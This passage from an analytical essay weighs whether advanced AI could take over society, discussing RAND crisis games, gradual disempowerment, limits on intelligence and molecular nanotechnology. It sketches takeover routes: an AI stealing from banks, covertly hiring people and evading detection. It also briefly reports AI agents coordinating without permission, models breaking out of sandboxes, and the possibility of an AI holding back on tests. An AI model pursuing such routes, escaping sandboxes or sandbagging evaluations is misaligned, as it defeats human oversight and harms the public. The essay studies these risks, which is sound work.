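Players in RAND's crisis games identified some of the same pressures. *Infinite Potential* summarizes 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and others responded to an imagined AI crisis. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programs could respond. If output grew while employment fell, a government would collect less income tax just as more people needed its help. Players also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough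 to resist governments. The games show what informed people expect when someone describes a crisis to them, which is only modest evidence about what will happen.

A gradual loss of control is easier to notice than a coup, and people could respond with taxes, ownership rules or laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. They might not if they feared losing to a rival country. RAND's players saw this dilemma in the rivalry between the United States and China, where slowing down could lose a country its position and speeding up could make it less stable. They found no easy solution.

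If AIs remain obedient and their owners collect the profits, a small group of people could gain more power than anyone has ever had, while most of humanity loses its influence. That would be a disaster for most people, but it would not be a takeover by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore share Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in institutions but are much less confident that institutions will protect anyone. Both accounts deny that the danger begins at one level of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a very capable AI can remain safe because people limit its power, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that even quite ordinary AIs can become dangerous because people keep giving them more power.

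### How an AI might get what it lacks

People who expect a takeover usually accept that an AI needs access, money and help, but reply that a capable enough AI could acquire them. Two of Yudkowsky's five examples of dangerous AIs are AIs that could do this.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, makes a similar reply to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND chose three methods without explaining why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. It also thinks RAND's test is too strict because it requires the AI to kill everyone directly, which conquerors rarely do. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that had gained control in this way could then cause extinction by any method, however slow.

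The distinction between takeover and extinction is sound, so someone could accept everything RAND found and still fear an AI takeover. The comparison with Rotterdam is less convincing, because the Dutch surrendered to a country that had invaded them with an army and an air force and had threatened to bomb other cities. The example shows that a powerful attacker may not need to kill many people to force a surrender, but it doesn't show how an AI would become that powerful.

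The reply is that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, hire people to do what it needed, and use the media to weaken resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AIs will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But an AI with money may not need that sort of persuasion, because most people will do ordinary work for pay without asking what it is for.

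Stealing and spending on a large scale would be harder to hide. Banks trace stolen money, suppliers check their customers, and employees talk. An AI might hire ten people without attracting attention, but probably not ten thousand. How much money and staff it needs depends on its plan, and self-copying machines appeal to people who imagine takeovers partly because they would reduce the need for both.

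Much of the disagreement is about *c*(*a*, *d*), the lowest capability at which an AI that starts with access *a* could take over a society with defenses *d*. More access lowers *c*, and better defenses raise it. If *c* varies a great deal with *a* and *d*, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no single threshold. Yudkowsky can accept that, because he needs to claim only that AIs will become capable enough to take over starting from an ordinary internet connection, even against the best defenses people can realistically achieve. The nanosystem example is an attempt to show that there is such a level of capability.

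### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The evidence has to come from events smaller than a takeover, which would settle the question too late. Researchers could test it most directly by giving successive AIs a little money and an ordinary internet account, under close supervision, and measuring how much more money, computing power and human help each could obtain. If better models obtained much more while banks and other institutions kept their usual checks, that would support the people who expect a takeover. If the checks stopped strong models about as often as weak ones, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. The results would be less informative if the AI knew about the test and held back.

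Current evidence about access is mixed. Some AIs have coordinated without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but Anthropic's tests found far less sandbox-breaking by Mythos 5.2 than by Mythos 5. That improvement may reflect the newer model's tendencies rather than its abilities, and the dispute is about abilities.

One way to test Grace's argument is to compare AIs that act alone with people who use equally capable AIs, both in long projects and in fast contests such as attacking and defending computer networks. If the people kept up, capability alone would give an independent AI little advantage. If they only slowed their tools down, her argument would be much weaker, and companies would have even more reason to remove people from decisions.

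Narayanan and Kapoor have named evidence that would count against their view. They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such abilities necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient. Their theory predicts that even after AIs have these abilities, laws, habits and organizations will delay the effects for years. If whole industries reorganized around AI within months instead, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

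How governments respond matters too, and RAND has begun to study this with a game called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times. Players advise the US president during a huge cyberattack that the government is struggling to trace. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computers for unknown reasons. In a real attack, the time officials took to identify the attacker and cut it off would measure *d* fairly directly.

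A gradual loss of control would show up in more ordinary statistics. Researchers could track how much of a government's revenue still comes from taxes on wages, how often managers overrule their AIs, and whether companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. RAND recommends that governments monitor the labor market in real time and learn to evaluate advanced AIs themselves instead of relying on AI companies' reports.

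## Whether a superintelligence would be close to omnipotent

Even an AI with money, computers and human help could do only what intelligence makes possible. People disagree about how far beyond human ability the laws of physics allow anything to go, and how close an AI could get to that limit. Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks a superintelligence could break those laws.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could develop technology far beyond ours. On the page of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that explains the book's ending, they say it is hard to predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that its technology would run close to the physical limits. Similarly, someone who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Yudkowsky and Soares's guesses include machines that pull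 hydrogen out of stars for fuel and a computer that runs on the whole energy output of a star.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have much larger memories. Evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for intelligent minds. It could not keep enlarging the human brain, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI developer can often just add chips. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that a superintelligence running on existing computers could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a year's worth of thinking would take about 53 minutes.

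These are good reasons to doubt that the human brain is the best possible brain, but they are weaker evidence of what a better one could achieve. A calculator does arithmetic millions of times faster than an accountant, but it doesn't make the accountant's company millions of times richer. The star-powered computer would also come after a takeover. To carry out the takeover, an AI would have to be sufficiently more capable than people, and that level may still be far below the limits of physics.

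### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a 2016 article on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky asks developers to consider what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. The AI passes if they can expect it to stay harmless or fail safely, for example by stopping to ask its users. If they expect it to do something destructive, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to get such power.

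Yudkowsky offers this as a design rule rather than a forecast. He imagines NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the rocket's software even if they expected no alignment for a hundred years, because the fault would mean that the software handled some general case wrongly.

The rule affects ordinary choices. For example, a plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button fails if a gain comes faster than the developers can react. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects such gains itself and pauses until somebody approves them. He also counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way around its security, even if everyone is sure it will find none.

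He still recommends physical precautions, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defense. For these precautions, he thinks it is reasonable to estimate what the AI can really do and to rely on the laws of physics as we understand them. That advice would make no sense if he expected the AI to be omnipotent.

An AI that passed the test would be safe at any level of ability, so nobody would need to know how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. But nobody knows how to apply the test reliably to a modern AI. A programmer can read a rule in ordinary software and work out what it would do in a strange case. Developers train today's AIs rather than write them, and MIRI stresses that they can't read an AI's goals from the result. Until they can, they have to rely partly on estimates of what AIs can do.

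### What gifted people can already do

People who doubt those estimates often say that intelligence is not magic. Expertium (2025) agrees in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, but replies that people use the word "magic" for things some humans can already do.

Expertium argues that if human intelligence can achieve surprising feats, a superintelligence would surprise us even more. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, once identified Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. After twenty minutes in a helicopter, Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet with the right number of floors and windows. Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against ten people. Two other examples are more relevant to controlling an AI. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender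 over the phone, and the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his empire from prison.

Readers objected to nearly every case. Rainbolt's video shows only his best guesses, and he credits deliberate practice for his skill. Any strong chess player has to picture positions several moves ahead, so playing blindfolded takes less extra skill than it seems to. American police generally don't let robbers trade hostages for an escape, so surrendering may have been in the robbers' interest. Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. One commenter, Cole Wyeth, concluded that most of the cases show what people can achieve in a narrow field with enough experience.

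Expertium replied that managing a network of allies and enemies is a form of intelligence too. Another commenter, Viliam, thought the real difference would be that one AI might have all these skills at once and use them in many places.

The objection about practice is weaker for AIs than for people, because a person's skill dies with them, while a company can train an AI once and copy it. The objection about resources is much harder to answer, because no amount of talent would have supplied the money in Guzmán's suitcases. His case supports the view that power comes from money and loyal associates at least as well as the view that it comes from talent.

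### How information limits a reasoner

Anecdotes can't show where the upper limits are, but mathematics can establish a few of them. The simplest concerns evidence. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One bit of evidence can at most halve the weight of the hypotheses that remain, so picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes at least

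log₂ *N* bits

Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information. The GeoGuessr player Rainbolt needs fewer than eight bits to tell which of 200 countries a photograph shows, and the photograph contains millions, although most of them have nothing to do with the country. People evidently overlook a lot of usable evidence, and a better reasoner could use more of it.

But no reasoner can get more out of the data than is there. If *D* is the data, *X* is the unknown fact and *f* is any way of processing the data, then

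*I*(*X*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. For example, a superintelligence could not deduce a long random password from its knowledge of physics. It would have to find a copy, watch somebody type it or get past the lock some other way.

A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post about the limits of prediction, gave a medical example with invented numbers. Suppose published research suggests that a food causes some condition in 30% to 70% of people. A superintelligence that read everything and analyzed shopping records might narrow the range to between 56% and 68%, but it would need new measurements to narrow it further. The commenter concluded that most stories of AI catastrophe are wrong, since even a superintelligence needs the right information and equipment, and people could control AIs by restricting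 both.

Another reader answered that this does not show where the limit lies for any task that matters, and that people are eagerly giving AIs more data and tools. Both readers have a point. Missing information can stop an AI, but only while the AI has no way to collect it.

### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling even for a mind with unlimited computing power. If the initial error is *e*₀ and errors double every *T*, then after a time *t* the error is

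*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens at

*t* = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by only one doubling time. A measurement a million times more precise extends it by about twenty, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If errors doubled every hour, that would add less than a day.

Pinball is worse. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, would after twelve bounces be

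10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 meters

or more than two centimeters. Nobody can eliminate the initial error, because heat and quantum effects make the position of anything slightly uncertain. Weather forecasts fail more slowly, but Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

They do not claim that chaos makes everything unpredictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. A superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. But in some systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

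The human brain may be partly chaotic, which would limit how precisely an AI could manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also mainly by Heninger and Johnson, puts the time scale of this chaos at under a second. If such chaos affects people's behavior, an AI could not test a thousand sentences on a perfect simulation of someone and choose the one that works, because the simulation would soon behave differently from the person. The AI would have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, as human manipulators do. But nobody knows how much neural chaos affects what people decide, and human manipulators manage quite well without simulating anyone.

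The same page describes a story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI in a sealed computer says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and a chain of events too complicated for anyone to follow ends with somebody building deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because somewhere in the chain the AI would have to predict something unpredictable. The objection is convincing, but AI Impacts also notes that the story isn't crucial to many people's views. Yudkowsky's own scenario is much more direct, since his AI gets someone to mix the ingredients by paying or tricking them.

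Heninger and Johnson think it unlikely that people with the help of narrow AIs could compete with a superintelligence. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people could, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson reply that chaos may reduce the advantage of greater intelligence, but that the argument does not show the advantage is close to zero.

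### How computation limits planning

An AI with perfect information might still not have time to work out what to do with it. A plan with *n* yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ possible versions. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ versions a second could check about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, enough to cover every version of a plan with 84 decisions. A computer a million times faster could cover only 104 decisions in the same time.

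Cleverer methods avoid checking every possibility, but for many problems nobody knows a method that is always fast. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution. As the essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* points out, that would be true for every reasoner, and a superintelligence would meet such problems in scheduling, planning and simulation.

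This is less restrictive in practice because the theory concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need the shortest possible route for its trucks. A superintelligence might also have much better shortcuts than ours. Computation is a more serious obstacle when a designer has to simulate molecules very accurately, or when an approximate answer is worthless. A guess at an encryption key is useless if it is only nearly right, though an attacker who can't calculate the key may be able to steal it.

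### The case for a ceiling near the human level

People could be very far below all these limits or quite close to them. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring what AIs can do, suggested in March 2026 that we may be fairly close, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

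Chollet accepts that clever individuals aren't quite at the bound, and that machines will be faster and have better memories. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools such as notes and computers.

How much more efficiently an AI could learn than a person depends on how close people already come to the best possible ratio of skill gained to practice, which nobody has measured. If the best possible ratio is 1 and a clever person reaches 0.8, no AI can be more than 25% more efficient, but if the person reaches only 0.001, an AI could be a thousand times more efficient. An AI with a poor ratio can still become very skilled if it gets enough practice. AlphaZero probably learned less from each game of Go than a person would, but it could play far more of them.

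Narayanan and Kapoor make a related claim about particular tasks. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many important tasks have a high irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the data available. For a prediction scored by its squared error,

expected error = irreducible error + avoidable error

and greater intelligence can reduce only the second term. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The best possible forecaster would always say heads and be right 60% of the time, so someone who is right 58% of the time has almost nothing left to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are in roughly this position with geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AIs will not meaningfully outperform them, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple tools.

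We can't tell from human forecasters' mistakes how large each term is. A forecaster who is often wrong may be nearly as accurate as the data allows, or may have missed something that a better forecaster would notice. Better data also shrinks the irreducible part. A person can't predict the toss of a fair coin, but a robot that films the toss with a high-speed camera might. An AI that could read millions of voters' private messages might forecast an election better than any pollster without being more intelligent.

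Smith had himself suggested, a year before Chollet's posts, that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in very little data. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when choosing where to have lunch. There may be no superhuman way to choose a restaurant. It's less clear whether seizing power is more like choosing a restaurant or doing mathematics, and it probably involves some of both.

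### Whether intelligence can keep growing

A high limit on intelligence would matter less if AIs could approach it only slowly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the idea that self-improving AIs will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume that AIs may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that the hypothesis requires after that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years.

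The faster scenarios therefore need growth that keeps accelerating. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, describes the process with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement requires. If optimization power rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, intelligence grows faster and, in theory, becomes infinite in a finite time.

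Thorstad expects recalcitrance to rise instead, because researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their spending, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

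He adds that one stubborn step can hold up a whole process. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the greatest possible speedup is

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

so making nine tenths of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. Building power plants and chip factories may be among the slow steps. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

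That last finding depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead gives a player about ten times the opponent's expected score, and an 800-point lead gives about a hundred times. Linear gains in rating can therefore turn an even match into a hopeless one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to every field, because some, such as weather forecasting, have no opponent to defeat.

Thorstad's other arguments are good reasons not to assume that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, but they are weaker against a short burst of growth. He accepts that falling research productivity may not severely limit progress that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. That much progress might be enough to make an AI dangerous. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast by October 2026 suggests that a burst is possible, though it is no evidence that one would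 last.

He concludes that without explosive growth, the argument for extinction that he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky loses its original motivation. He may be right about that argument, but Karnofsky's argument from numbers does not depend on explosive growth.

### What copies, speed and memory could add

Smith's July 2026 reply to Chollet starts from a similar idea. He argues that even if AI never becomes much more intelligent than a clever person, it would still combine human-style intelligence with the abilities of a computer. He is writing about productivity, not takeover, and gives three examples.

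The first is the ability to make copies. Smith compares adding minds by building data centers to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

The second is knowledge that no single person has. Zeiss, a German company, makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among employees. An AI that received data from sensors and cameras all over a factory might discover such tricks quickly by suggesting one small change after another.

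His third example is what he calls "cloud laws," regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague. Language seems to follow some, since AIs can write fluently although nobody has reduced language to simple rules. Smith wonders whether economies, or the flow of air and plasma, do too. If so, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary software could keep up, because people would have to put each pattern into words to share it. So far, though, language is the only convincing example, and some of the others may be chaotic.

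The Zeiss example supports both sides of the argument about an AI takeover. An AI with access to the factory could learn its methods unusually fast, but without access it could not work them out just by thinking. The same may be true of much of the knowledge needed to build advanced machinery.

### Which limits would stop a takeover

Whether a limit would stop an AI depends on what its plan requires.

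| What the plan requires | The obstacle | What the AI might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting exactly what one person will do in a month | Chaos, perhaps including chaos in the brain | Approach many people and adjust to their answers |
| Knowing who will win an election | Irreducible error | Prepare for either result |
| Knowing a fact that its data doesn't contain | Missing information | Measure it, if it has instruments and time |
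| Finding the best of all possible plans | Computation | Use one that is good enough |
| Building a machine that works | No general obstacle from chaos or computation | Choose parts that behave predictably, and test them |

In each case the AI gives up on perfect foresight and relies on preparation or correction. People do the same when they build roofs without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos made planning impossible, it would rule out human achievements as well. Anyone who argues that chaos keeps AIs from going much further has to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and there is little reason to believe that.

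Feedback also changes the mathematics. Suppose an AI measures a chaotic system with an error of *e*₀ and corrects its course at intervals of τ. Between corrections, the error grows to at most

*e*₀ × 2^(τ/*T*)

If the AI makes a correction every doubling time, the error never exceeds twice the AI's measurement error, however long the process lasts. The corrections must be fast and strong enough, but the AI doesn't need to forecast far ahead. Fusion reactors use fast control systems in this way to hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. A reader commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

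An AI that relies on feedback has to stay in contact with whatever it is steering. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the forum version of Heninger and Johnson's post, suggests that if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's head. Another comment points out that the AI would face opponents with feedback of their own who, unlike a pinball, could notice its moves and undo them.

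Opposition matters most when a plan has many steps. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 90% chance of working. With one attempt per step, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI can retry each failed step once, each step's chance of success rises to 99%, and the plan's to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. However, a failed attempt to steal money or deceive an official may alert people, and the AI may then get no second try. An AI that has to act in secret may therefore face its own first critical try.

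An AI can practice the parts of a plan that it can simulate or test in private, but it can't practice its first open move against a government. It would do better with plans that have few steps it can't practice, which is another advantage of self-copying machines.

General arguments about the limits of intelligence can't settle whether an AI could build such machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, specifying the AI's abilities and equipment, and then estimating how long it would take to develop the technology. For a nanosystem, the estimate depends first on whether chemistry allows one at all, and then on how many experiments the AI would need to build one that works.

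## Whether the molecular machines are physically possible

One kind of nanosystem is certainly possible, because every living cell is a set of molecular machines that can copy itself. People disagree about whether anyone could build something much stronger and more versatile than a cell. The best-known candidate is the factory proposed in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which would use molecular tools to build stiff objects, mostly out of carbon.

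### How Drexler's factory would work

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that interviewed Drexler, reports that he calls "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularization and does not claim that his machines could make every possible object. Critics, however, often picture a tiny robot that picks up single atoms and can make anything.

His process starts with mechanosynthesis. *Nanosystems* proposes tools for this that would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, less than the distance between neighboring atoms in diamond. Each tool would perform more than a million operations a second.

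The tools must be stiff because heat makes every molecule jiggle. If a tool has stiffness κ and the absolute temperature is *T*, its position typically varies by

σ = √(*k*_B *T* ÷ κ)

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter strays by about 0.02 nanometers. It is more than 0.1 nanometers off in a given direction only about a millionth of the time. A tool one tenth as stiff would be that far off about 12% of the time, and would often bond its molecule to the wrong atom. This is a large part of the reason for using diamondoid.

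A single tool could never make anything big. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a tool that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years. To finish in Drexler's 10,000 seconds, a factory would need

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁵ tools

all working at once. The smallest devices would make small parts, and larger machines would join the parts together.

Nobody could make that many tools one at a time, so the machinery has to copy itself. If the number of devices doubled every hour, starting from one, there would be enough after 53 hours. The devices would also need energy, raw materials and a way to shed heat. A factory that copies itself from purified chemicals supplied by people is much easier to imagine than a machine that copies itself using air and sunlight, but only the second could spread as Yudkowsky's story requires.

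### The case from living cells

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes several machines that already work at this scale. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use as fuel, has a rotor that turns as protons flow through it, like a water wheel. Many bacteria swim by spinning a propeller with a motor of more than a million atoms. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along nerve cells, takes up to 200 steps a second.

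If stiffer machines are possible, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, evolution never made them because it proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. An arm for placing carbon atoms is useless until it's finished. Even the freely rotating wheel, which is simple for an engineer to make, seems to have evolved only three times, always at the scale of molecules.

They also think evolution favored weak materials because mutations are more likely to produce useful variations of them than of structures full of strong bonds. Weak forces hold a protein in shape, so a random mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still does something useful.

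The weakness of proteins is easy to exaggerate. Strong covalent bonds link a protein's chain from end to end, and weaker forces mainly determine how it folds. Many proteins that unfold when heated refold as they cool. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, also benefit from being flexible, because many change shape to bind a molecule and release it. Nature may therefore lack diamond machines because evolution couldn't reach them, or because soft machines are better at most of what a cell has to do.

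Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have outperformed biology before. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much cargo as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast. But no aircraft can repair itself or build another aircraft. Engineers have surpassed living things at many individual tasks by relying on mines, factories and power stations, and the nanosystem in Yudkowsky's argument would have to work without them.

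### Machines that exist on paper

Drexler's designs are very small. One planetary gear has only about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. *Nanosystems* also sketches an arm that can move and turn in every direction. The original sketch would have taken millions of atoms, but a later design that specified the position of every atom needed only 2,596. These counts show how compact a machine could be, but not how anyone would put the atoms in place.

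Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out a more complete example in 1998. He designed an artificial red blood cell one micron wide, essentially a pressurized tank with a wall of diamond or corundum. By his estimate, the wall could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. He chose an operating pressure of 1,000 atmospheres, which left a hundredfold margin of safety. At that pressure, he calculated, the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours.

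Freitas also considered how the device would run on glucose from the blood, how its sensors and computer would work, and whether it would settle out of the bloodstream. Yudkowsky and Soares think his exact design might well fail, but they use it to estimate how far natural blood cells are from the physical limit. They add that engineers need only one design to work. This is a good reply to someone who finds a flaw in one design, but it is less helpful if every design depends on the same difficult step, such as building a flawless diamond shell molecule by molecule.

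In another paper, Freitas calculated that machines living on sunlight and air could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, because some of the calculation's assumptions are too cautious and others are not cautious enough. For example, Freitas gave the machines heavy shielding because *Nanosystems* had wrongly assumed that a single hit from radiation would disable one. All these figures assume a machine that can feed itself and keep working outdoors.

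### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

The proposal's most famous critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of sixty carbon atoms. He published his objections in 2001 and debated Drexler in print two years later.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a cryonics newsletter, summarizes the two problems Richard Smalley raised. The "fat fingers" problem is that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once. Controlling each atom would take a separate finger, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not all fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom reactive enough to bond to the tool may not come off it.

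Drexler replied that his tools, which have no fingers, would bring a whole reactive group to the right place, where ordinary chemistry would determine how the nearby atoms rearranged. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions this way. Smalley then asked what liquid the machines would work in. He argued that enzymes need water and that a system that works in water can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler's tools would work without liquid, which avoids that limit but makes enzymes only a partial precedent.

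Stickiness is a real difficulty for the machine Drexler proposed, though the fat-fingers objection applies only to a different one. When a tool pulls away, the weakest bond along the line usually breaks. If that is the bond between the tool and its load, the load stays behind; otherwise, the tool takes the load away again or tears an atom out of the surface. A designer therefore has to get the relative strengths of several bonds right at every step, for every kind of surface that appears as the object grows.

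### Heat, water and the 2006 review

In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, the British physicist Richard Jones accepted nature as proof that nanotechnology is possible. But he thought Drexler had copied the wrong model by shrinking the gears and rods of ordinary engineering.

Water is as thick as syrup to a machine less than a micron across. Water molecules batter it from all sides, and its parts tend to stick to whatever they touch. A rigid machine would have to overcome these forces, but cells make use of them. Random motion brings the parts of a protein complex together in the right arrangement, stickiness holds them there, and flexible proteins do work by changing shape.

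Jones also doubted that very small pieces of diamond would keep their designed shape, since atoms at a surface have unused bonds and may rearrange to form new ones. He expected friction to be severe in machines with so much surface for their size. A factory that works in a vacuum also has to take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules, any of which could ruin a reactive tool.

To address some of these problems, Drexler and Freitas proposed sealing the reactive tools inside a stiff shell, fitted with rotors that admit only the right molecules. Nobody has built such a rotor out of diamondoid, so this solution also exists only as a design. Jones concluded that people were much more likely to succeed by improving on the machinery of cells or imitating it. If he is right, diamond machines are unlikely to work, but that doesn't rule out molecular machines in general.

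A committee of the US National Research Council considered the proposal in 2006, at Congress's request. It found that people could calculate how such factories might perform, but could not reliably predict which reactions the factories could carry out, how often errors would occur, or how fast and efficient the factories would be. It did not call the factories impossible. Very few experiments had tested the theory, and the committee recommended funding researchers who could produce more.

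### The attempt to work on diamond

Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked with Drexler on molecular computers, had started the Nanofactory Collaboration a few years earlier. They planned to have many tools assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. titotal found that every publication the project listed was theoretical or computational.

One of these papers simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool held the pair between two germanium atoms, which bind carbon less tightly than other carbon atoms do. Lowering the pair onto the diamond was easy because the new bonds released about 3 electron volts. Removing the tool and leaving the pair behind took about 5 electron volts. A machine could supply that energy by pulling, but pulling the pair off the diamond along with the tool would take less.

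In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found that surprising, since the carbon would always have to end up in the higher-energy state, but did not feel expert enough to reject it. The first paper also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tip would be useless if it picked up hydrogen from another tool.

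Only an experiment could settle which simulation was right. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* describes a 2005 debate at which Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, complained that nobody had taken even the most basic step, removing one hydrogen atom from diamond. He had criticized the carbon-placing tool in detail, but he supported the research and agreed to try the experiments.

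Moriarty's group began working with diamond in 2008. After ten months, it had only a few blurry images of the surface, and it gave up. Moriarty told titotal that the problems were mostly practical. The microscope's tip often loses its sharp end. On silicon, the researchers could restore it by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The group then switched to silicon, where it had much more success and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

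By 2023, titotal considered this line of research "fairly dead." That year, Moriarty observed that nobody had used a microscope's probe to build even a crude three-dimensional structure, despite more than thirty years of moving atoms on surfaces.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

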